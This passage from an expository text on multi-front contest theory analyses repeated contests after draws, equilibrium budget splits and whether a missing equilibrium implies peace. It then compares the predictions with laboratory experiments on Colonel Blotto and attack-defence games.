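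De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues simulated 100,000 contests at each starting ratio they tried and got matching results. They also point out that if r is between 0.745 and 0.791, a single draw makes the weaker side the richer one.

In the running example, one draw is enough to pass the limit, since 0.641 is above 0.63. The probability of "peace" (the paper's term) is then 0.707 instead of 0.5. Changing γ on a front with no fighting alters the predicted outcome, because it changes what the weaker side could gain by fighting there.

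### Fighting again until one side wins both fronts

In the restoring game, a draw returns both sides to exactly where they started. If they fight again after every draw, the contest ends only when one side wins both fronts in the same round. Let T be the probability of a draw. The stronger side can win in the first round, or in the second after one draw, and so on, so its overall chance is

pq + T·pq + T²·pq + … = pq / (1 − T)

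The bottom of the fraction is the probability of a decisive round, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Dividing the stronger side's chance of final victory by the weaker side's therefore gives

[p / (1 − p)] × [q / (1 − q)]

The odds on the two fronts multiply. If both sides use the same split, the stronger side's odds are (1/r)^γa on one front and (1/r)^γb on the other, and their product is (1/r)^(γa + γb). Repeated fighting on two fronts therefore gives the same result as one fight on a front whose technology parameter is γa + γb, as de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues show. Their final formula is correct, but the sum they print above it starts at the second term, which leaves out victory in the first round.

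The running example becomes a single front with γ = 2.5. The stronger side's odds are 2^2.5, or 5.66 to 1, so it eventually wins with probability 0.850. The misprinted sum would give 0.381. Each round is decisive with probability 0.551, so the contest lasts 1.8 rounds on average.

De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues assume that the sides use the equilibrium split of a single round every time, and they limit the result to cases where that equilibrium exists. Neither assumption is necessary. Suppose the stronger side sends a share s of its budget to front a in every round, and the weaker side sends a share t. The stronger side's odds of final victory are then

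(1/r)^(γa + γb) × [s^γa (1 − s)^γb] / [t^γa (1 − t)^γb]

The stronger side controls only the top bracket, and the weaker side controls only the bottom one. Each side wants its own bracket to be as large as possible, whatever its opponent's split. Setting the derivative to zero gives the same answer for both:

share sent to front a = γa / (γa + γb)

In the running example this is 0.8, the split that equally strong sides would use in a single round. A side that uses it also guarantees its result even if the opponent changes its split from round to round or picks it at random. If the stronger side uses it, its odds of winning any round that ends the contest are at least 5.66 to 1, so its chance of final victory is at least 0.850. The weaker side can guarantee its 0.150 chance in the same way.

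The general split formula gives the same answer. If the sides will keep fighting after a draw, the draw value is the stronger side's chance of winning from then on, which is 0.850. With this value, the formula assigns four times as much force to the conventional front as to the guerrilla front.

If both sides use the single-round split of 0.757 instead, the stronger side's chance is still 0.850, because equal splits cancel. A larger mistake by one side has a greater effect. If the stronger side divides its force evenly while the weaker side uses 0.8, the stronger side's chance falls to 0.777.

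This equilibrium exists for every resource ratio and every pair of γ values. When γ = 5 and r = 0.5, a single round has no pure equilibrium, but here both sides send 90.9% of their resources to the conventional front, and the stronger side eventually wins with probability 0.978. The weaker side no longer gains by abandoning that front, because it could then never win both fronts and would eventually lose.

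The same argument applies to n fronts if a side must win all of them in one round and the sides fight again after any other result. The technology parameters add up, and each front receives a share of the budget equal to its γ divided by the total. Adding a lottery front to the two in the running example brings the total to 3.5. The shares are then 57% for the conventional front, 29% for the lottery front and 14% for the guerrilla front, and the stronger side finally wins with probability 0.919.

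However, a clean sweep may take a long time. On ten lottery fronts with r = 0.5, the stronger side is almost certain to win in the end, but the contest lasts 58 rounds on average. Both armies are unlikely to return to full strength after each round.

An analyst can allow for the possibility that fighting stops after a draw. Suppose that each draw in the running example has an even chance of ending the fighting, with both sides keeping their original resources. The draw value is then the average of 0.667, the stronger side's share if the fighting stops, and its expected share if the fighting continues. Solving for that expected share gives 0.797, which lies between 0.768 for a single round and 0.850 for a fight to the finish.

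Costs matter even more when each round requires new spending. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies contests of this kind, in which the sides choose their efforts battle by battle. Suppose two equal sides fight on the running example's fronts for a prize worth 1, can save what they don't spend, and must spend again after every draw. Each front still has a pivot value of one half, so by the marginal condition each side spends 0.25 on the conventional front and 0.0625 on the guerrilla front in every round, the same as when a draw splits the prize.

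But half of all rounds end in a draw, so the sides spend these amounts twice on average. Each would spend 0.625 for an even chance of winning 1, losing 0.125 on average, so it would do better to stay out. Each side would also spend 0.625 on a single front with γ = 2.5, which is above the limit of 2 for a pure equilibrium.

### Why a missing pure equilibrium does not mean peace

De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues say that a side fights if it expects to end up with more than it has now, and that peace prevails when neither side expects this. The definition is reasonable, but they then test for peace by whether a pure equilibrium exists. They take the sides to fight if there is one and to remain at peace if there is not. By this test, large differences in resources bring peace in the restoring game, and small differences bring peace in the capture game.

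A missing pure equilibrium means only that at least one side has to randomise. It doesn't show that either side would choose peace, because neither game includes the option of not fighting. To find out whether a side would choose peace, an analyst has to compare its current resources with what it expects from a fight, including one in which the sides randomise.

In the restoring game, the richer side always gains by fighting. Its expected gain, r·pq − (1 − p)(1 − q), is positive whenever its odds of winning a decisive round exceed 1/r. It can secure odds of at least (1/r)^(γa + γb) against any reply by sending γa/(γa + γb) of its force to front a. Those odds exceed 1/r because one front has a γ above 1, which puts γa + γb above 1 as well. This argument is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's payoffs.

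Take γ = 5 and 0.5 with r = 0.5, a case in which the authors find peace. If the richer side sends 90.9% of its force to the conventional front, it gains at least 0.149 on average, whatever the weaker side does. It can do better still. Calculation gives a mixed equilibrium:

- The stronger side always sends about 59% of its budget to the conventional front.
- The weaker side sends everything to the guerrilla front 83% of the time. Otherwise it sends about 90% to the conventional front.

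The stronger side then expects to end with 1.238, and the weaker side with 0.262. For comparison, when r is just above the threshold of 0.776, the stronger side expects a gain of 0.219. Its reason to fight is at least as strong in this supposedly peaceful case as at the edge of the region where the authors expect war.

The richer side can also secure a gain in the capture game for any r below 1. It needs to send nearly everything to the conventional front and a very small force to the guerrilla front. It then gains on average whether the weaker side opposes it on the conventional front, where the richer side has the larger force, or goes to the guerrilla front, where the richer side has the smaller one. The weaker side's one awkward reply is to send almost everything to the conventional front, which leaves the richer side with the larger force on both. But the richer side then has so little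 on the guerrilla front that any loss there is smaller than its gain on the conventional front.

In the earlier example, the sides had 0.814 and 0.686 after two draws, and the authors said fighting would stop. If the richer side sent 95% of its force to the conventional front, it could expect to hold at least 0.915 after another round.

This comparison looks only one round ahead, as the authors' definition does. A ruler who expected several more rounds would also have to consider how a draw affects them, especially if a draw could make the other side richer. In *A Theory of Power Wars*, Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari study players who look ahead this way when a war shifts power without eliminating the loser. They identify a mismatch between military and political power as the key driver of war. In the restoring game, looking ahead does not remove the richer side's incentive to fight. In the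 running example, a fight to the finish is worth 0.850 × 1.5 = 1.275 to the richer side, compared with 1 if it stays at peace.

When a side must win both fronts and a draw restores resources, the sum of the technology parameters also shows who gains if both fronts are poor-rewarding. If γ is 0.6 on each front, the poorer side would gain on average from a fight for resources on either front alone, but the total of 1.2 gives the richer side the advantage in the combined contest. If γ is 0.4 on each, the total is 0.8 and the poorer side has the incentive to fight.

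### Who can start a fight

In both games, the two sides' holdings always add up to 1 + r, so if the richer side expects to gain, the weaker side expects to lose the same amount. If a fight requires both sides to agree, it never starts. If one side can start it alone, the richer side does so for any r below 1. Neither case has a threshold at 0.776 or 0.791 that separates war from peace.

For wars, it is usually more realistic to assume that either side can continue the fight without the other's consent. In the model by Dziubiński and colleagues, any ruler can attack a neighbour, and the wars end only when every ruler chooses peace. If two rulers remain and the success function is rich rewarding, at least one attacks. A takeover bid or an advertising campaign doesn't need the rival's consent either, but a sporting contest or a duel does.

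Three of the same researchers later worked on a model with one-sided attacks. In *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, De Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 agents on a grid who could cooperate with their neighbours, exploit them or fight them. A contest took place whenever at least one of two neighbours was a fighter. Agents tended to copy richer neighbours. Fighters were usually poorer than the cooperators they attacked, so they needed contests in which resources counted for little, and they died out when γ was above about 0.6. Peace in this model comes about because fighting fails to make agents rich, and this explanation does not involve whether an equilibrium exists.

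The destruction caused by fighting explains peace more convincingly in the two-front games. In the running example with the restoring rule, the richer side's expected gain is 0.019 when r is 0.95, because the sides are almost equally likely to win. It rises to 0.151 when r is 0.5, and falls to about 0.07 when r is 0.1, because there is little to take. If each round destroys a tenth of what each side ends up holding, the richer side gains by fighting only when r is between about 0.18 and 0.68. Dziubiński and colleagues find the same pattern in their model when war destroys resources. A richer ruler attacks only if the difference in resources is neither too small nor too large.

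Leaders may also weigh gains and losses differently than their countries do. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli assume that war breaks out if either country wants it, and they define political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of the losses. If neither leader is biased, at most one country wants to fight. In the running example without costs, the weaker side has a 0.083 chance of gaining 1 and a 0.469 chance of losing 0.5, so its leader would want war only with a bias above 2.83. Both sides would then choose to fight, although they could not both gain.

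Jackson and Morelli also show that a payment between the countries can always prevent war between unbiased leaders, provided the country that receives it can commit to peace. With the 10% cost of fighting and r = 0.5, the richer side expects 1.036 from a fight and the weaker side 0.314. Any payment between 0.036 and 0.186 from the weaker side would leave both better off than fighting.

Without a binding promise, the payment itself has to remove the incentive to attack. *Peace agreements without commitment* (Beviá and Corchón, 2009) shows how this can work when the poorer side is the aggressor. In the model, either side can declare war, and both then choose how much of their resources to commit to a single front. Suppose the sides own 1 and 0.2, γ is 1 and neither can recover what it commits. The poorer side commits everything, but the richer side commits only 0.290, because committing more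 would reduce what it expects to end up with. The poorer side wins 41% of the time and expects to end up with 0.290, which is more than the 0.2 it started with, so it attacks.

If the richer side gives the poorer side 0.1 before any war, the poorer side has 0.3 and no longer gains by attacking, because it has more to lose and its opponent has less to take. The richer side keeps 0.9, whereas it would expect to have 0.420 after a war. Beviá and Corchón compare such payments to the gold and silver that Rome gave Alaric in return for lifting his siege of the city in 409.

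The same method does not work in the running example, where the richer side is the aggressor. With the 10% cost of fighting, the weaker side would have to hand over about 0.27 of its 0.5 to make an attack not worthwhile. That would leave it with 0.23, less than the 0.314 it can expect from fighting. Beviá and Corchón similarly conclude that, on a single front, no payment prevents war when γ is above 1 and war is not very costly.

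## Comparing the theory with how people play

Economists have tested many of these predictions in laboratory experiments, usually with students who divide tokens among boxes on a screen to earn small sums of money. The students tend to win about as often as theory predicts. But they use too many tokens when they could save some, concentrate on too few fronts, and sometimes repeat a split when they should vary it.

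### When one side must hold every target

In theory, an attacker who needs only one target should attack all of them if they are lottery fronts, and at most one if they are auction fronts. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) tested both predictions in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, using 96 students and four targets. Half the students played on lottery fronts and half on auction fronts. The defender earned 200 tokens for holding all four targets, and the attacker earned either 40 or 80 for winning at least one. Both sides paid for all the force they sent. Each student played 40 rounds against changing opponents and took both roles.

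| Fronts and attacker's stake | Prediction | No targets attacked | One | Two or three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | Always all four | 10% | 44% | 22% | 24% |
| Lottery, 80 | Always all four | 5% | 46% | 17% | 32% |
| Auction, 40 | One (80%) or none (20%) | 28% | 61% | 5% | 6% |
| Auction, 80 | Always one | 11% | 70% | 7% | 12% |

On lottery fronts, attackers concentrate their effort, although theory predicts that they will spread it. They attacked at most one target in 54% of rounds with the lower stake and 51% with the higher one.

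This mistake does not cost the attacker many tokens. If the attacker's stake is 40 and the defender plays as predicted, the best attack on a single target has an expected payoff of 5.4 tokens, compared with 7.8 for attacking all four. Kovenock and colleagues also matched the students' actual attacks with actual defences, leaving out attacks that cost more than twice the predicted amount. With the lower stake, single-target attacks earned 3.8 tokens on average and four-target attacks earned 6.7. With the higher stake, the figures were 23.4 and 29.5. The gap almost disappears when all attacks are included, because attackers who covered every target were also more likely to overspend heavily.

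Defenders came closer to the theory. On lottery fronts with the higher attacking stake, they should in theory cover all four targets 83% of the time and none otherwise, and they actually covered all four 84% of the time and none 12% of the time. On auction fronts with the same stake, they covered all four in 62% of rounds, almost exactly as predicted. The amounts they sent matched the theory less well. On lottery fronts, defenders should send one fixed amount to every target whenever they defend, but the amounts ranged from 0 to about 50.

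### When each front counts separately

Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, studied the sum rule with fixed budgets. In their experiment, 128 students played in pairs on eight equal fronts, with 200 tokens for the stronger side and 120 for the weaker. Each student played 15 rounds on lottery fronts and 15 on auction fronts.

The theory predicts that the stronger side will win 62.5% of lottery fronts and 70% of auction fronts, and in play it won 64% and 71%. These win rates are a lenient test of how players split their forces, because a split that differs from the equilibrium can produce nearly the same rate. On lottery fronts, the equilibrium split is 25 tokens per front for the stronger side and 15 for the weaker. If the stronger side instead puts 20 on four fronts and 30 on the other four, it still wins 61.9% of them against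 a weaker side that puts 15 on each.

The splits varied a great deal. In the last five rounds on lottery fronts, the stronger side chose exactly 25 tokens 43% of the time, and the weaker side chose exactly 15 tokens 37% of the time. Neither figure had changed much since the first five rounds. On auction fronts, the weaker side left some fronts empty and the stronger side usually covered them all, as theory predicts. But both sides chose very small and moderately large amounts more often than predicted, and amounts in between less often.

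Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017) found a similar pattern in committees where a majority and a minority each had a fixed number of votes to divide among several issues. The minority won as often as predicted, even though its members did not follow equilibrium strategies. According to Casella and colleagues, minority voters understood that they had to concentrate their votes unpredictably, and their exact choices mattered less.

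Players may do worse when they have no chance to learn. In 2012, Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein reported on a large online tournament with six fronts and equal budgets. Each player chose a single division of the budget, which was matched against every other player's. The players departed significantly from equilibrium, as Montero and colleagues note in *Majoritarian Blotto contests with asymmetric battlefields*.

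### When a majority wins everything

Duffy and Matros compared the sum rule with majority rule in a 2017 experiment. Each of 144 students had 120 tokens to divide among four lottery fronts of unequal value, and played 20 rounds under each rule. Under majority rule, a side had to win fronts worth more than half the total value. Half the students played with the first set of values below, and half with the second.

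| Value of front | Sum rule, predicted | Sum rule, average | Majority rule, predicted | Majority rule, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set: 35 | 42 | 44.6 | 40 | 34.7 |
| 30 | 36 | 39.7 | 40 | 45.1 |
| 25 | 30 | 27.7 | 40 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 12 | 8.0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Second set: 45 | 54 | 60.1 | 60 | 58.9 |
| 25 | 30 | 31.8 | 20 | 22.7 |
| 20 | 24 | 19.1 | 20 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 12 | 9.0 | 20 | 18.9 |

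The front worth 10 provides the clearest test. In the first set it can never decide who has a majority, and in the second it matters as much as the fronts worth 25 and 20. Under majority rule, students sent it an average of 4.3 tokens in the first set and 18.9 in the second, so they were not simply following the values on the screen. But they still sent it tokens 57% of the time in the first set.

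Individual splits were further from equilibrium under majority rule than under the sum rule. Duffy and Matros suggest that pivot values are harder to work out than shares of the total value. Students who made large errors under one rule also tended to make them under the other.

Errors of this size by one side hardly change what the other should do. Under the sum rule with the first set of values, the best reply to the students' average split is 42.2, 36.1, 30.1 and 11.7, which is almost the same as the equilibrium split. Duffy and Matros found that the equilibrium split was a best reply to average play in all four conditions.

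Errors can do more harm on auction fronts. Montero and colleagues gave 148 students 120 tokens each and had each play 45 rounds against the same opponent, under the same majority rule. The winner of each round earned 50 pence. The three versions of the contest had different sets of values.

| Values of fronts | Share sent to first front, predicted | Share sent to first front, actual | Only just enough fronts to win, predicted | Only just enough fronts to win, actual |
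|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 35% | 7% | 42% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 42% | 6% | 32% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 58% | 49% | 8% | 31% |

Students sent fewer tokens to the large front than the theory predicted, and they more often put all their tokens on the smallest group of fronts that could win them the contest. They became less likely to concentrate their tokens this way over the 45 rounds, but still did so more often than predicted.

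Montero and colleagues calculated the split that would have done best against all the students' choices in each version. It would have won about two thirds of the time, compared with half in equilibrium. With five fronts, the best split put only 11 of the 120 tokens (9%) on the large front, compared with an equilibrium average of 58%. So moving closer to equilibrium does not necessarily help against opponents who are also departing from it.

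Players also tend to cover just enough fronts when they choose their own spending. Mago and Sheremeta (2012), in *Multi-Battle Contests*, studied majority contests on three auction fronts, with 72 subjects and a prize worth 100. The theory predicts some spending on all three fronts, but 35% of the time players spent on only two. They also spent more in total than predicted.

Their experiment included contests in which the fronts came one after another. In theory, both sides spend heavily on the first front and the loser then gives up, so the contest ends at the second. Players instead spent less than predicted on the first front and more on later ones, and contests often reached the third. In *New Hampshire Effect*, Mago and Sheremeta (2017) found evidence that winning the first front gives a strategic advantage. But Klumpp and Polborn's argument that sequential primaries save money also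 depends on how readily the loser stops spending.

### Why players spend too much

The experiment on attack and defence shows how much players can lose by overspending. Each table cell gives the predicted figure followed by the actual one. Force is the average number of tokens per target.

| Fronts and attacker's stake | Attacker's force | Defender's force | Attacker's chance of success | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
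|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 3.2, 4.4 | 16.1, 19.4 | 0.52, 0.51 | 7.8, 2.7 | 32.2, 20.6 |
| Lottery, 80 | 5.3, 7.8 | 13.1, 19.3 | 0.74, 0.68 | 37.8, 23.6 | 0, −14.1 |
| Auction, 40 | 4.0, 4.4 | 20.0, 24.4 | 0.40, 0.33 | 0, −4.5 | 40.0, 36.2 |
| Auction, 80 | 6.3, 7.7 | 15.6, 15.8 | 0.69, 0.68 | 30.0, 23.2 | 0, 1.7 |

Players overspent by 20% to 47% on lottery fronts and by 1% to 22% on auction fronts. Because both sides overspent, the attacker's chance of success stayed fairly close to the prediction, but payoffs were mostly well below predicted levels. Two groups lost tokens on average, although anyone could have avoided a loss by spending nothing.

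One explanation is that people enjoy winning, so the prize is worth more to them than its cash value. If this raised both sides' stakes by 30%, for example, predicted spending on lottery fronts would also rise by 30% and the chances of winning would stay the same. The results roughly fit this pattern with the lower attacking stake, but fit it less well with the higher one, where the attacker succeeded less often than predicted.

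Players may also misjudge their chances, act on impulse or make mistakes. Kovenock and colleagues list such explanations from earlier research, but their experiment does not distinguish between them. They also measured the students' willingness to take risks and found no interesting link with how the students played.

Placing extra value on winning can't explain why players choose the wrong fronts. An attacker who values success more should spend more on lottery fronts but still attack all of them. In a majority contest with fixed budgets, players gain only from overall victory, so valuing it more does not change the best way to split the budget.

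### Rules of thumb and limited reasoning

Many of the wrong splits can be explained by a simple rule of thumb, which is to compete on only as many fronts as are needed to win. An attacker who follows it chooses one target, and a player in a three-front majority contest chooses two fronts. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that the same rule could explain why attackers came so close to the theory on auction fronts. If so, the match does not show that the attackers had worked out the equilibrium.

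But not all attackers can have followed this rule regardless of the success function. With the lower stake, they attacked at most one target 89% of the time on auction fronts and 54% on lottery fronts, compared with 81% and 51% with the higher stake. Some attackers evidently recognised that spreading is more useful when each front is a lottery.

Alternatively, players may reason only a step or two ahead. In the three-front contest, a player might start from an even split of 40, 40 and 40, then move to 60, 60 and 0, which beats it. A further step is 61, 58 and 1, which beats 60, 60 and 0 two thirds of the time if the opponent chooses the empty front at random. Arad and Rubinstein interpreted the choices in their tournament as this kind of reasoning, applied to several features of a split at once.

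Montero and colleagues looked for signs of these steps in how long students took to decide. Students took an average of 7.7 seconds to choose the even split, 8.6 seconds to choose the second split and 12.7 seconds to choose the third. The second split was by far the most popular, with 26% of all choices.

These times fit step-by-step reasoning, but they also fit a rule of thumb, since a player who just covers two fronts would choose 60, 60 and 0 quickly too. The pattern doesn't hold with five fronts. Students took 10.1 seconds to put 100 tokens on the large front and 5 on each of the others, but 13.1 seconds to divide their tokens evenly, even though the first split beats several popular choices and should require more thought. Students may have been quick because they were repeating a familiar split, in which case the time is weak evidence of how they first arrived at it.

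Changes over the 45 rounds are better evidence that players were learning to anticipate their opponents. Players covered more fronts and used fewer round numbers as the rounds went on, which suggests that they were trying to beat common choices by a token or two.

The order of the fronts also had a small effect. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, students sent slightly more to fronts on the left of the screen, even though all eight were worth the same. In Duffy and Matros's experiment, displaying the fronts in a different order changed average allocations by less than 5 of the 120 tokens.

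### Why players repeat themselves

Chowdhury and colleagues examined whether players on auction fronts vary their splits more against an opponent who can see their past choices. Half the students faced changing opponents who could not see their past choices, and half faced the same opponent throughout. The table shows how often students sent the same amount to an auction front two rounds in a row.

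| | Changing opponents | Same opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side | 52% | 18% |
| Weaker side | 36% | 24% |

Students repeated themselves much less when an opponent could take advantage of it. They tended to send more to a front they had just won when opponents changed, but not against a fixed opponent. Varying the amounts was associated with higher earnings only against a fixed opponent. Much of the repetition was therefore a harmless shortcut and does not show that people cannot randomise.

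Some people are still better at these contests than others. Montero and colleagues found that students who changed their splits more from round to round won more often in all three versions of the contest. In one pair, a student won 34 of the 45 rounds. Gaps this large were more common than they would be if both players in every pair had an even chance in each round.

### Adjusting a prediction for real players

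If the sides can save resources, they are likely to spend more and gain less than the equilibrium predicts. The predicted chances of winning need less adjustment, provided both sides overspend to a similar extent. The range of 20% to 47% on lottery fronts comes from a single experiment, so it is more useful for testing whether a conclusion changes than as a general correction. If budgets are fixed, total spending needs no adjustment.

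When a side needs to win only some of the fronts, the analyst should also test what happens if that side ignores the others more often than predicted. In the running example where the stronger side must win both fronts, suppose the weaker side sends everything to the guerrilla front half the time instead of a third of the time, and otherwise keeps to its equilibrium split. The stronger side does best by sending about 57% of its budget to the conventional front instead of 62%, but this change raises its chance of winning both fronts by only 0.2 percentage points.

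The weaker side's choice of front matters much more. If it sends everything to the conventional front, the stronger side, using the same 62% split, wins both fronts with probability 0.606 instead of 0.465. The experiment on attack and defence does not show which choice is more likely, because all its targets were identical.

An opponent's past behaviour best predicts its next split when it has had little reason to vary it. A firm that enters many markets against different rivals may repeat the same plan in each, while one that has faced the same competitor for years has had more reason to become unpredictable. An analyst advising one side can look for repeated choices, but a plan designed to exploit them is riskier than an equilibrium plan if the opponent changes its behaviour.

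None of these experiments combined fronts with different values of γ in one contest, so they provide no direct evidence on how people would divide forces between a conventional and a guerrilla front. They also provide no direct evidence on how people would act if a draw led to another round, because the majority and attack-and-defence contests always had an overall winner.

The players were also mostly students making quick decisions alone for small sums, while armies, firms and campaigns have staff, advisers and far more at stake. Organisations might make fewer simple mistakes, but their leaders might also care more about winning. The experimenters told the players the budgets, the success function and the combination rule. A real commander or campaign manager has to estimate all three, and could reason perfectly but still choose a poor split because the estimates were wrong.
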